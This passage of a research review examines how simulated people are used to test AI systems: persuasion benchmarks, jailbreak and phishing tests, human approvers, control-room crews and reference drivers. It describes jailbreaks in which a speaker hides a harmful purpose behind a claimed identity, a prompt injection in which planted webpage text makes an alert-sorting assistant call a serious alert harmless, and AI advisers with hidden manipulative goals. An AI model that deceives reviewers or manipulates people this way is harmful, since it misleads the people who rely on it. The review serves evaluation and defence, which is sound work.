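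$$\Delta_{\text{GPT-5}} = (97.00 - 97.27)\times(-1) = 0.27, \qquad \Delta_{\text{repetition}} = (8.00 - 97.27)\times(-1) = 89.27.$$

The scores are the same if the figures instead measure agreement with the claim itself and the persuader supported it. In both cases, the script offered no reason and scored 89 points higher than GPT-5.

The fourth row of the table compares matched conversations in which the persuader argued for a claim and against it. For example, the prompted listener went from 1 to 93 when the persuader argued that felons should regain the right to vote. When the persuader argued the opposite, the listener started at 99 and stayed there. With such a listener, a chatbot's score would depend partly on which side it had to argue.

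### Why the ranking depends on the listener

Moore and colleagues tested six persuaders on each listener, with 405 conversations per pairing. The persuaders were the repetition script, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The script ranked second in persuasiveness with the plain listener, first with the prompted listener and last with the belief-network listener. Gemini 3.1 Pro also looked much less persuasive with the belief-network listener than with the other two.

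Suppose an AI company adds safeguards to any model that is more persuasive than bare repetition. The choice of listener would then determine which models get them. Of the same five models, one would get safeguards with the plain listener, none with the prompted listener, and all five with the belief-network listener.

If a listener were equally gullible with every persuader, the scores would be too high but the ranking would still be right. The problem arises because listeners respond to different tactics. A persuader that uses what the listener overrates will look too dangerous, and one that uses what it underrates will look too safe. (Training a persuader against such a listener would teach it the overrated tactics.)

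The second kind of error is worse for safety. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) found signs of it using data from ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change it. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of the people they addressed, but only 24% of the simulated listeners on average. Only about 1% of the replies were of this kind, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, a chatbot that manipulates people through their emotions could pass a test with these listeners.

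The same study shows how much the results can depend on the model and its instructions. Chen and colleagues took 3,016 pairs of replies, where one reply in each pair had changed the poster's view and the other hadn't. Eight models played the posters and judged whether each reply had changed their view. They were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged about 80% of the replies to have changed its view, while GLM-4.7 judged only about a third to have done so. When Gemini predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer, it judged that about 20% had changed the poster's view.

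These models were given only the post as information about each poster, and a person might also have struggled to guess from it what would convince a stranger. The low accuracy is therefore weaker evidence against simulated listeners than the swing from 80% to 20%, which came entirely from a change of instructions.

### How strong the case for the belief network is

Moore and colleagues never had people talk to the repetition script, so nobody knows which of the three rankings is closest to the human one. Most people would probably want a reason before changing their minds about censorship. But the belief network's resistance to repetition is largely built in. The force of a claim depends on its use of logic, emotion and authority, and the instructions for scoring logic exclude bare assertions, so a script that only asserts the claim gets a force close to zero, and $LR_{a,n}$ stays close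 to 1. The result confirms that the listener works as designed, but it would take a trial with people to show that they behave the same way.

The human-likeness scores have a similar weakness. The belief-network listener is instructed to keep its replies short, ask questions and object to some arguments, while the plain listener gets almost no instructions about style. The judge model read the replies as well as the belief reports, so some of the 17-point gap may come from better writing instructions. Moore and colleagues also report 50 human conversations in this comparison but list only 32 in the group they came from. A judge model's standard for human-like behavior also needs to be checked against people.

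The replay test is the most direct comparison with people. Moore and colleagues started each listener with the beliefs that a real participant had reported, ran the conversation again, and measured how far the results were from people's. The errors were 0.143 for the belief network and 0.145 for the other two listeners. People who had started with similar beliefs differed from one another by 0.151. A listener's error can be lower than this human figure because a typical response may be closer to a given participant's than another individual's response is.

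The belief network has almost no advantage on this test. Moore and colleagues call the result a pilot, and it covers one topic and 76 people. Two thirds of the error measure concerns related beliefs, which could hide a difference on the main claim, the part that matters most.

The replay test also shows why a listener can seem accurate and still fail. With GPT-5 as the persuader, the plain listener did about as well as the belief network, even though bare repetition could move the plain listener by 89 points. A check with one ordinary persuader is weak evidence of how a listener will react to an unusual one, and a new AI model may well argue in unusual ways.

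### Comparisons with people

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain et al., 2026) compared people's decisions with those of simulated listeners. Its 120 human participants made choices such as whom to hire or where to invest, with advice from an AI that sometimes had a hidden goal. When it did, participants who weren't warned chose the option that served that goal 65.4% of the time. Simulated listeners did so 34.7% of the time, but they were tested on a wider set of scenarios and with different models, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

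Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulated listeners with the same adviser in the four scenarios that people had faced. Any single listener model predicted people's choices badly because its decisions varied too little from run to run. Averages over several models came close to the human rates in three of the four scenarios. But when a second AI warned the listener about manipulation, the simulated listeners followed that AI's advice much more closely than people did, except in the investment scenario. A test with these listeners would make the warning system look more effective than it is.

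It is also hard for models to predict how far a particular person's belief will shift, even from the whole conversation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden incentive, such as to sell something or to make the person depend on it. Four models then predicted each person's final belief from the transcript and the person's starting belief.

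The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, with a typical error of 20 to 22 points. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have been nearly as accurate. The prediction task was also easier than playing a listener, because the transcript already contained the person's own replies. The models predicted the average change better, to within three points. But one model overestimated the effect of harmful incentives, which would distort a comparison between an honest chatbot and a manipulative one. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

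Some methods use no listeners and instead have a judge model look for manipulative language. Shen and colleagues tried several of these, and nearly all of the scores were unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved. The one exception was a rating of overall persuasiveness, and its correlation with belief change was only 0.14. Manipulative language doesn't always change people's minds, and a chatbot can persuade them without using any phrase that a detector would flag.

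People's reactions also depend on their history with an adviser, which a simulated listener that starts afresh doesn't have. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five questions with an AI, on subjects such as physics and probability. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been helpful persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When they didn't learn the answers, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively, and Jones and colleagues treat the two AIs as equally persuasive in that case.

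Walter rarely finds out whether a chatbot's advice was right, so he is more like the participants who got no feedback. A language model that plays him may already know the right answer, as the clones in the Funhouse Mirrors study often did, and so reject bad advice that he would accept.

What people know about AI can also affect how easily it persuades them. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, gave some of their 274 participants a tutorial on how developers train language models, while the rest watched a video on the history of AI. An AI then asked them for money or recommended a hotel. The tutorial reduced the odds of persuasion by 42% (95% interval 4% to 65%). If the AI would otherwise have persuaded 40% of people, this reduction would mean it persuaded about 28%. As people learn more about AI, a simulated listener that matches today's users could therefore become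 easier to persuade than real users.

A direct test of the rankings wouldn't cost much. Moore and colleagues paid participants $2.50 for a text conversation that typically took about nine minutes. At that rate, testing each of the six persuaders on 100 people would cost $1,500 in payments. If belief change varied as much as it did in Shen and colleagues' study, the estimated difference between two persuaders would have a margin of error of about six points. That is precise enough to show whether bare repetition comes anywhere near a strong persuader, but not to rank models that are nearly equal.

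### Training a manipulator

A simulated listener that reacts as people do would also help someone who wants to manipulate people. A developer could use the listener's change in belief as the reward in reinforcement learning and train a persuader over many thousands of attempts. Inaccurate listeners offer some protection, because a persuader trained on them may learn tactics that don't work on people, but this protection shrinks as listeners become more accurate.

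Moore and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They recommend that anyone who trains a persuader this way limit its strategies, keep it under human oversight and test it for deception. But they have released the listener's code under a license that allows almost any use, so nobody has to follow this advice. For now, the replay results suggest that the listener would help a manipulator little more than an ordinary language model would. Moore and colleagues leave open whether persuaders that learn to persuade simulated listeners can also persuade people.

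Companies that build a better simulated listener could publish the scores but keep the listener private, so that outsiders couldn't train AI systems to persuade it. An accurate clone of a particular person would need even more care, because anyone who stole it could practice on the clone before approaching the real person.

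## Simulated attackers, victims and approvers in security tests

Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot can also look up prescriptions and draft refill orders. An attacker may then pose as a nurse to get a patient's records, or send an employee a phishing email, which tricks the reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. A pharmacist has to approve each order, and all of this happens among thousands of ordinary visits to the website. A clone can play any of these people in a security test, but what a pass means depends on the role.

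| Role of the clone | What the clone does | What testers measure | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile user | Tries to get forbidden help or data from the target system | Share of attempts that succeed | The target system withstood these particular attempts |
| Deceived person | Reads a scam and decides how to react | Share of clones that fall for it, with and without a warning or filter | The clones were safe, and people are too if they react the same way |
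| Approver | Accepts or rejects what an AI system proposes | Share of harmful proposals that get through | Review works if the real reviewer misses no more than the clone |
| Background user | Produces ordinary activity | Whether a defence can pick out an attack | The defence works on activity with this mix |

### Hostile users

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to provide help its developers trained it to refuse. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) presents a security-testing tool and uses it to test for jailbreaks in which the speaker hides a harmful purpose behind an innocent one. Each of the 25 test conversations combines a forbidden topic with one of five claimed identities: a teacher, a police officer, a lawyer, someone worried about a friend, or someone worried about a relative. Four of the six topics appear with all five identities, so testers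 can keep the topic fixed and change only who seems to be asking. The simulated attacker has no other personal traits.

The researchers ran every conversation in two ways against nine openly available models. In one version, the attacker followed a fixed script whatever the target system replied. In the other, a small language model could rewrite each message after the first in light of the last reply. A judge model then decided whether the final answer contained harmful instructions, and the researchers checked its decisions by hand. The counts in their tables give these totals:

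| Harmful answers according to | Fixed script | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers | 19 of 225 (8%) | 108 of 225 (48%) |
| The judge model | 60 of 225 (27%) | 113 of 225 (50%) |

Adapting the messages made the attack nearly six times as successful. Lempinen and colleagues explain that in the scripted conversations, the attacker's next line often no longer fitted what the target system had just written. A target system could therefore pass the test because the attacker's messages had stopped making sense.

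The drift also led to errors by the judge model, which had instructions for the adaptive version. Of the 60 scripted conversations it marked as harmful, 44 were false alarms. A tester who relied on the judge alone would have concluded that adaptation only about doubled the success rate. For three of the nine models, the judge counted fewer harmful answers with the adaptive attacker than with the script, while the researchers counted more.

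Each model had each conversation only once per version, whereas the tool's own report recommends at least 100 runs, so the figures for single models are rough. No human attackers tried the same tasks, so the 48% isn't an estimate of how often they would succeed.

### People who are deceived

*Toward Building Behavioral Testbeds for Security and Privacy* (Asadi, Appiah and colleagues, 2025), presented at SOUPS, a conference on usable privacy and security, proposed a collection of "crash dummies" for security tests. The collection has 128 personas, drawn from 35 published articles and sorted into regular users, attackers and security professionals. A tester describes a situation step by step and lists the possible actions at each decision. After reading a suspicious email, for instance, a persona can delete it, mark it as spam, click a link or download the attachment.

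They planned three measures. A diversity index rises when personas take different actions, and a discovery score counts the weaknesses found per scenario. The third measure, the Persona Fidelity Index, is meant to show whether a clone acts in character:

$$\text{PFI} = \frac{C \cdot S}{|C|\,|S|}.$$

Here $C$ lists the persona's traits, each scored from 1 to 5, and $S$ lists the scores a language model gives the clone's behavior. This formula compares the proportions between traits and ignores their overall level. Suppose a persona scores 1 on risk tolerance, impulsiveness and trust in strangers, but its clone clicks on everything and gets 5 on all three. The index is then $15/(\sqrt{3}\sqrt{75}) = 1$, a perfect match. A better index of this type would still compare the clone only with its description. The plan includes human graders and a comparison with three security analysts on how many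 weaknesses each finds, but no comparison with how ordinary users react.

The proposal includes output from only three of its 128 personas, and results for the full set do not appear to have followed. No published study appears to have given people and their simulated counterparts the same phishing emails and compared their reactions. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) mentions earlier work that gave GPT-4 personality traits to simulate reactions to phishing, but notes that most studies of automated phishing still need people to judge whether an email works.

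A simulated click rate is hard to interpret without such a comparison. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026), simulated employees could click links and open attachments, but their instructions told them to watch out for phishing. Real employees usually open their email without that reminder. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) shows how much the wording of instructions can matter for AI agents that handle email. The paper puts people's susceptibility in controlled exercises at roughly 9% to 20%, while the agents could fail more than 97% of the time under instructions chosen to make them fail. These agents weren't imitating people, but a clone is also a model with instructions, so a tester could probably reword the instructions until the clones clicked 15% of the time. That would match the human average without showing that the clones fall for the same emails as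 people.

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to checking simulated people against real ones. It turns 15 human studies of security and privacy into 30 tests, none of them on phishing. Twelve models had average scores between 50 and 64 out of 100, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Tests of behavior had the lowest average score, 56.

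That number says less than it seems to. Most of the behavior tests compare how often people do something in two situations, such as revealing a secret on a casual website and on a formal one. If $r$ is the ratio of the two simulated rates, in the order that made it larger than 1 for people, the score for $1 < r \le 100$ is

$$50 + 50\,\frac{\ln r}{\ln 100}.$$

If the simulation shows no difference between the situations, $r = 1$ and it scores 50. If real people reveal a secret 1.4 times as often on the casual site, a simulation with exactly that ratio scores 54, while one that exaggerates the ratio to 100 scores 100. A high score therefore shows that the simulated effect is large and in the right direction, but not that it is the right size.

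The study does show how much a persona's wording can matter. One test was meant to show whether people would give a website real information if it linked to its privacy policy. Clones whose personas described their general views on privacy almost always gave fake information, with or without the link. When the personas described how the person acts in such situations, all 100 clones gave fake information without the link, but only 21 did with it. A company that tested a phishing warning this way might find it useless or highly effective depending on how the personas were worded.

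Clones that each read their email alone would miss the effects of people talking to one another. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing exercises, includes one in which insecure reactions fell by about 43% from the first week to the second, possibly in part because users had warned each other.

Companies that run phishing exercises already have most of the data for a proper comparison. They could give clones the same emails, without mentioning phishing, and check whether the emails that fooled the most employees also fool the most clones. (Clones of particular employees that passed this check would also be useful to an attacker choosing a bait.)

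### People who approve

Many companies rely on a person to stop an AI system's mistakes. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) argue that human review is a security control like any other, so testers should try to make it fail. In their example, an AI assistant that sorts security alerts reads a webpage where an attacker has planted text. The assistant then describes a serious alert as harmless and recommends closing it. A human analyst must confirm the closure, but may have little information beyond the misleading summary.

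Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue that review is stronger when people see independent evidence, know where information came from, and have the time and authority to disagree. They want testers to account for workload, time pressure and screen design. The paper reports no experiment, but its testing procedure would suit the pharmacy. Testers would run the same case many times, with and without the planted text, and record what the pharmacist approves. They could then vary how many orders are waiting, how long the pharmacist has for each, and whether the screen shows the patient's full record or only the chatbot's summary.

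If a share $q$ of the chatbot's orders is harmful, the share of all orders that are harmful and still get through is

$$H = q \times m(w, t, e),$$

where $m$ is the share of harmful orders that the pharmacist misses, given the workload $w$, the time per order $t$ and the evidence on the screen $e$. Suppose 1% of orders are harmful, and the pharmacist misses 10% of these on a quiet morning but 60% when the queue is long. Then $H$ rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. An average over the day would understate the danger from an attacker who waits for the long queue.

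A clone is informative in these tests only if it misses the attacks that people miss, and people can miss a lot of them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an AI agent that the researchers had secretly manipulated. Only 8.6% noticed an attack, and specialists did worse than others on some tasks. If a pharmacist reviewing an agent's orders did no better, about 91 of 100 manipulated orders would go out. A clone that caught 60 of the 100 would make the review step look far safer than it is.

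Interviewing the pharmacist wouldn't necessarily fix this, because 75.3% of the participants were confident they could perceive risks from AI. A clone built from what such people say about themselves might be as watchful as they believe they are. Testers would need to record actual decisions, including mistakes, and check the clone against them.

They would have to do so at several workloads. A language model that reads each order in a new conversation doesn't get tired, so it checks the hundredth order as carefully as the first. Telling it that it is exhausted may change how it writes without changing what it detects. The clone should also see only what the pharmacist's screen shows, and its instructions shouldn't reveal that the test is about security, because the participants in the human study didn't know that.

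Warnings need to be tested separately. In the same study, they often increased people's trust in the agent, but they helped when they interrupted the work and made it easy to verify what the agent had done. A clone that followed warnings too readily, as the simulated listeners in *LLM Wardens* mostly did, would make an ineffective warning appear to work.

A clone may also fail in a way that no pharmacist would. Planted text that manipulates the chatbot could manipulate the clone as well, because both are language models, whereas a pharmacist who saw it would probably just find it strange. In that case the test would exaggerate the danger. Testers can look for this by using a different model for the clone, although two models may share the weakness. (People who supervise industrial machinery face similar pressures, but they also have to react to a process that keeps moving.)

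### Background users

Some clones don't need a language model. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) describes a copy of a company network built to train and test defences. The network has five ordinary users, played by small programs called Droids, and two computers that an attacker already controls. A configuration file lists the Droids' simple actions, such as opening web pages or fetching files from a server, and adds random choices and delays so that no two runs are identical. The attacker's programs use the same building blocks.

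The target system is a neural network that classifies network connections as harmless or as one of four stages of an attack. It uses 26 measurements of each connection, such as its duration and the amount of data. These don't include the user's reason for opening a page, so a Droid needs no goals, beliefs or manner of speaking, only traffic with realistic timing, volume and variety.

Hürten and colleagues scored the detector with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. It scored 0.88 on traffic like its training data and 0.82 when the delays between actions were more realistic. In another version of the network, its score fell to 0.27. About 216,000 of the 238,000 connections there were failed address lookups, caused by browsers trying to send usage data to an outside service. Better imitations of the five users wouldn't have prepared the detector for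 this, since their software generated the extra traffic. The researchers haven't yet compared the simulated traffic with real traffic, so a company can't use the 0.88 to predict how well the detector would work on its own network.

Simple scripts are not enough when the background users have to react to content. If a test includes a phishing email, for example, one of those users has to read it and decide what to do.

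### What a successful or failed attack proves

A simulated attacker doesn't have to resemble a human one to prove that a weakness exists. If it gets a chatbot to reveal a patient's records, the weakness is real, however odd the conversation was. Testers still have to read the chatbot's answer, because a judge model can raise false alarms, as it did in AVISE. They also have to check that a real attacker would have the same access, which is why Allahbakhsh and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it uses a path that is feasible under stated assumptions.

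A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because the next attacker may use a different kind of attack. By the researchers' count, four of the nine models in AVISE gave no harmful answers in any of the 25 scripted conversations. If these conversations were a random sample of such scripted attacks, the calculation used earlier for the chatbot Ash would put the highest plausible success rate at about 11%. But against the adaptive attacker, three of these four models gave harmful answers in 16 or 17 of 25 conversations, and the fourth did so in two. The 11% limit applies only to scripted attacks like those tested.

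*AgentPhishing* (2026) also found that AI agents that handle email could do well on existing phishing emails but still fail when a program used their reactions to improve the attack. Human attackers also adapt, and they can spend weeks on one target or use what they know about a company. A chatbot that withstands an adaptive simulated attacker may therefore still fail against a determined person.

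Clones of victims and approvers don't provide this kind of proof, even when they fail. If a clone of the pharmacist approves a dangerous order, that reveals a weakness in the pharmacy only if real pharmacists would make the same mistake. A chain that can afford only a few human participants should therefore have them review orders and read suspicious emails, and leave most of the attacking to machines.

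## Models of the people who operate AI systems

Operators are harder to clone than customers because they often can't put off a decision. A pharmacist who isn't sure about one of the chatbot's orders can let it wait while she looks something up, but a reactor, a self-driving car or air traffic keeps moving while its supervisor thinks. A customer's clone mostly has to write believable messages, whereas an operator's clone has to notice the right thing at the right moment, often after a long period when nothing happened.

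Suppose Lena is supervising a car that drives itself. Whether she brakes in time depends on where she is looking, how tired she is, how often the car has been right before, and how quickly her foot reaches the pedal. A transcript would contain none of this. A language model that plays Lena has no gaze and no reaction time unless its builders add them. Operators also have training that shapes what they do under stress, and many work in teams, where a junior member may keep a doubt to himself. (Deployers are easier to simulate, since they reach the target system mainly through written instructions.)

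### Crews in a control room

Engineers have estimated operators' mistakes since the 1960s with human reliability analysis. An early method, THERP, splits a job into steps that a person gets right or wrong and assigns each an error probability. Analysts then adjust that probability for conditions such as time pressure. In simplified form,

$$p = p_0 \prod_i s_i,$$

where $p_0$ is the normal error probability and each $s_i$ is the multiplier for one condition. If an operator normally misreads a gauge once in 1,000 times, and hurry multiplies this by 10 and poor training by 2, then $p = 0.02$.

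This calculation leaves out what crew members say to one another. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *TEAM-SimHRA* that such exchanges were decisive in two nuclear accidents. They say that the crew at Three Mile Island in 1979 held on to a wrong diagnosis for about 138 minutes despite growing evidence against it, and that at Chernobyl in 1986 the deputy chief engineer's authority kept his subordinates from objecting to a dangerous test.

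Xiao and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play three members of each crew. Each role came with a description of the person's knowledge, duties, rank and behaviour under stress. The Three Mile Island simulation had 15 rounds of about ten minutes each, and the Chernobyl simulation had 12 rounds of about two minutes. A round has three steps:

1. The software adds the next events from the historical record to a shared log.
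2. The crew members speak in order of rank, each after reading the whole log.
3. A moderator, also a language model, compares their behaviour with their roles, the stage of the accident and what the real people did. If someone strays, it sends that person a hidden note to correct them in the next round.

At the end, a judge model scores the log on five measures. Decision delay is the time until someone names the right diagnosis or remedy. The incorrect procedure rate is the share of procedural decisions and statements that are wrong. Communication suppression measures how much crew members withhold concerns or ignore those of others. An authority cascade occurs when pressure from the top reaches the most junior member. Frame lock, scored from 0 to 10, measures how firmly the crew sticks to a wrong diagnosis.

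The judge returned complete scores for 23 of the 30 Three Mile Island runs and 19 of the 20 Chernobyl runs. The average scores compare with the historical record as follows.

| Measure | Three Mile Island, simulated | Three Mile Island, record | Chernobyl, simulated | Chernobyl, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision delay | 133.8 min | 138 min | No recovery in any run | No recovery |
| Incorrect procedures | 36.9% | About 36% | 36.1% | 0–15% |
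| Communication suppression | 100% | About 100% | 100% | About 100% |
| Authority cascade | 11 of 23 runs | Yes | 19 of 19 runs | Yes |
| Frame lock | 4.4 | At least 3 | 0.2 | Not applicable |

Ten Three Mile Island runs (43.5%) and ten Chernobyl runs (52.6%) met all of the criteria that Xiao and colleagues had set for each accident. Every other run failed because of its incorrect procedure rate, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Xiao and colleagues blame the judge's scoring and regard the pass rates as lower bounds on how faithful the simulation is. The incorrect procedure rate doesn't distinguish the two accidents, because its average was almost the same for both, although the historical rates are far apart.

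The close match in decision delay isn't independent evidence that language models behave like a nuclear crew, because all of the reported runs used the moderator. Its job included stopping crew members from finding the answer earlier than the real crew did and correcting juniors who challenged their superiors too assertively. In pilot runs without it, crew members found the answer too early, juniors were too assertive, and the crews dropped the wrong diagnosis too soon. Xiao and colleagues compare the moderator to the unspoken social constraints in a real control room, but those constraints don't depend on how the accident turned out. The moderator relied on the historical record, which wouldn't exist for an accident that hasn't happened yet.

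The pilot runs are arguably the more useful result for testers. They suggest that a simulated crew reasons too well by default, as the clones in the Funhouse Mirrors study did. Testers who used such a crew to evaluate a plant's AI adviser would probably overestimate how quickly people catch the adviser's mistakes.

The choice of accidents also makes the match easier. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data probably included accounts of both, and the roles used the real people's names. Both crews also failed, so a simulation in which every crew stays silent and fails would match much of the record. The result would be more convincing if the method also reproduced incidents in which the crew spoke up and recovered.

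Xiao and colleagues list four limits: the unstable procedure score, the use of a single language model, the fixed rounds, and the runs lost because the judge's output was unusable. The rounds also remove much of the difficulty of working in a control room, because every crew member reads every word and waits for a turn. Nobody mishears an instruction or misses one while looking at a gauge. The simulated control room had no AI system, so the study doesn't show how a crew would react to one.

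### An airspace without cloned controllers

Engineers usually use "digital twin" to mean a replica of a physical system, as in *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (Liu and David, 2025). *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes such a twin, built to test AI systems for air traffic control. The twin copies the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages, where aircraft fly between airports, but not the controllers. An AI controller does their work in the simulation, and human controllers judge the result.

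The twin includes the centre's 32 sectors, its routes, the weather, and the agreements on how aircraft pass from one sector to the next. It draws on records of more than 20 million flights. Aircraft outside the sectors under test repeat recorded flights. When one enters a test sector, a statistical model takes over and flies it as the AI controller instructs. The model varies speeds and rates of climb, because real aircraft differ in weight and airlines follow different procedures. The AI controller has access to a wind forecast but not to the simulated wind that moves the aircraft. A simple program simulates the pilot's responses, which can include delays and misunderstood instructions.

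Pepper and colleagues can check this model against radar data. Its average error in the rate of descent of Boeing 737-800s was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for a standard industry model.

Software scores each AI controller on how often aircraft get too close, how much fuel they burn, and how well it follows the handover agreements. The simplest scenarios run up to 200 times faster than real time, which suits training by trial and error. But Pepper and colleagues don't think the scores capture a controller's judgement, so qualified controllers watch the AI controller on a display like their own, inspect its planned manoeuvres if it provides them, and can take over individual aircraft. They can also control a neighbouring sector themselves.

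AI controllers also take an exam designed for people. NATS, the company that runs the control centre, trains new controllers on a course that typically takes five months. The team recreated the course in the twin, including 31 practice exercises. To check these, they replayed trainees' recorded instructions and compared the resulting flight paths with the originals. In every exercise, the average errors were well below the limits instructors had suggested, which were 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally.

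Two AI controllers took the assessment in January and August 2025, with three 30-minute runs each. A separate assessor reviewed the results before the final judgement. The controller that follows written rules was rated "Unsatisfactory" for all four skills in January, but "Satisfactory" for three of them in August, when it came close to passing.

This arrangement avoids the need for a cloned operator. Radar data can show whether a simulated aircraft descends realistically, and experienced people assess what is harder to measure. But they can assess only a few of the thousands of hours of work that the software can run. The twin also simplifies the busier airspace around London's airports, and testers have to set up emergencies such as radio failures by hand.

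Pepper and colleagues propose combining the twin with AI controllers to simulate the whole of air traffic control, for example to try out new routes. The AI controllers would then act as clones of human ones. Passing the exam wouldn't qualify them for that, because it can show that an AI controller does the job well enough, but not that it becomes overloaded when a person would. Trainees' recordings could provide a better test, since NATS has 32 human runs of each exercise, enough to see whether an AI controller hesitates and makes mistakes in the same places as people do.

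### Drivers as a standard

Car regulators use simulated people to set a standard rather than to predict what a particular person will do. A reference driver model defines what a competent driver would have managed in the same situation as an automated car, so regulators can judge whether the car should have avoided a crash. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains that the reference has to be a careful and competent driver because an unsafe car could pass if it were compared with a poor one.

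*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without driver input. Such a system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex offers two driver models as guidance on which collisions count as preventable.

The first model brakes but never steers. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, describe its response when another car cuts in:

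1. The simulated driver begins to perceive the danger when the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its own lane.
2. Recognising the risk takes 0.4 seconds and getting to the brake another 0.75 seconds, a total of $\tau = 1.15$ seconds.
3. The driver then brakes if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is under 2 seconds. Otherwise the driver waits until it is.
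4. Braking increases at $J = 12.65$ m/s³ for $t_r = 0.6$ seconds, until it reaches $a = 7.6$ m/s².

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when a car doing 20 m/s cuts in ahead of it. The closing speed $\Delta v$ is 10 m/s. If the other car's speed stays constant and the driver brakes right after the reaction time, the smallest gap that avoids a crash is

$$g_{\min} = \underbrace{\Delta v\,\tau}_{\text{reacting}} + \underbrace{\Delta v\,t_r - \tfrac{1}{6}J t_r^3}_{\text{braking builds up}} + \underbrace{\frac{\left(\Delta v - \tfrac{1}{2}J t_r^2\right)^2}{2a}}_{\text{full braking}} \approx 11.5 + 5.5 + 3.9 \approx 21\text{ m}.$$

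If the gap is 25 m when the other car leaves the middle of its lane, it shrinks to 13.5 m during the reaction time. The time to collision is then 1.35 seconds, so the reference driver brakes at once and ends up about 4 m behind the other car. A crash at this distance counts as preventable, and the automated car has to avoid it. With an initial gap of 18 m, the reference driver would crash too, so the collision counts as unpreventable. In this example, every tenth of a second of reaction time moves the boundary between preventable and unpreventable crashes by a metre.

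With these values, a driver closing at more than about 26 m/s needs more than 2 seconds' worth of distance to brake. Under the 2-second rule, the reference driver would therefore brake too late and crash, however large the initial gap. Olleja and colleagues note that the regulation includes no justification for its values, though a Japanese industry document contains some background.

The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, reacts to risk gradually. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² when a situation is becoming unsafe and at up to 6 m/s² when a crash is close.

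Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes recorded in the cars of American volunteers. In each case another car had cut in and the driver had braked just in time. The researchers removed the driver's braking, kept the car at a constant speed, and used each model to determine when to brake. The first model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three cases. The second generally braked much earlier than the drivers, possibly because it overreacted to small sideways movements.

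Comparing a model with people who avoided a crash is slightly unfair, since drivers who did crash aren't in the sample. But only three of the initial 685 recorded events were crashes, so their absence probably doesn't explain the result. The volunteers weren't chosen for their skill, and a "competent and careful" driver should do at least as well as they did. If the first model is too slow, regulators who rely on it may excuse crashes that ordinary drivers would have avoided.

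Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, adjusts its reference driver's reaction time to the situation. Its model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver who always has their eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes the response time as a linear function of how long the conflict takes to build up:

$$T_{\text{response}} = \alpha + \beta\,T_{\text{build-up}}.$$

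Waymo estimated this relationship from people who had their eyes on the road. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the reference driver react faster, which makes the test stricter. Waymo uses a smaller $\alpha$ for conflicts with people such as pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with other vehicles.

The standard therefore depends on whose reactions it uses and how fast they are. A proposed change to the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from UNECE, the UN body that oversees these vehicle rules, would treat the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no single method would count as better than the others. They could then avoid a flawed formula, but their safety claims would be harder to compare.

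### Over-reliance and tests of the whole team

A reference driver is always attentive, but Lena may be distracted. Regulation 157 allows for distracted drivers by requiring the car to switch off any films or games on its built-in screens when the system asks the driver to take over. To test the handover, a clone of Lena would have to look up from a film, work out what is happening and decide what to do. A reference driver would be far too good at this to represent her.

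The longer Lena's car drives well, the less closely she may watch it. Over-reliance means trusting an automated system more than its performance justifies, for example by accepting its decisions without checking them. Over-reliance can cancel out an improvement in the AI system. For example, a new version of the pharmacy's chatbot might cut the share of harmful orders from 2% to 1%. If the pharmacist then checks less carefully because errors are rare, and misses 70% of the harmful orders instead of 30%, the share of orders that are harmful and get past the pharmacist rises from 0.6% to 0.7%.

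Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for testing people and AI systems as a team. They cite earlier work in which making an AI system as accurate as possible on its own could make the team perform worse, because people struggled to predict the behaviour of a complex model. They propose three levels of testing:

1. Test the AI system alone to screen its basic abilities, which is quick and cheap.
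2. Test it with simulated partners while developers are still changing how it works with people.
3. Test it with real participants before deployment, when the outcome matters most.

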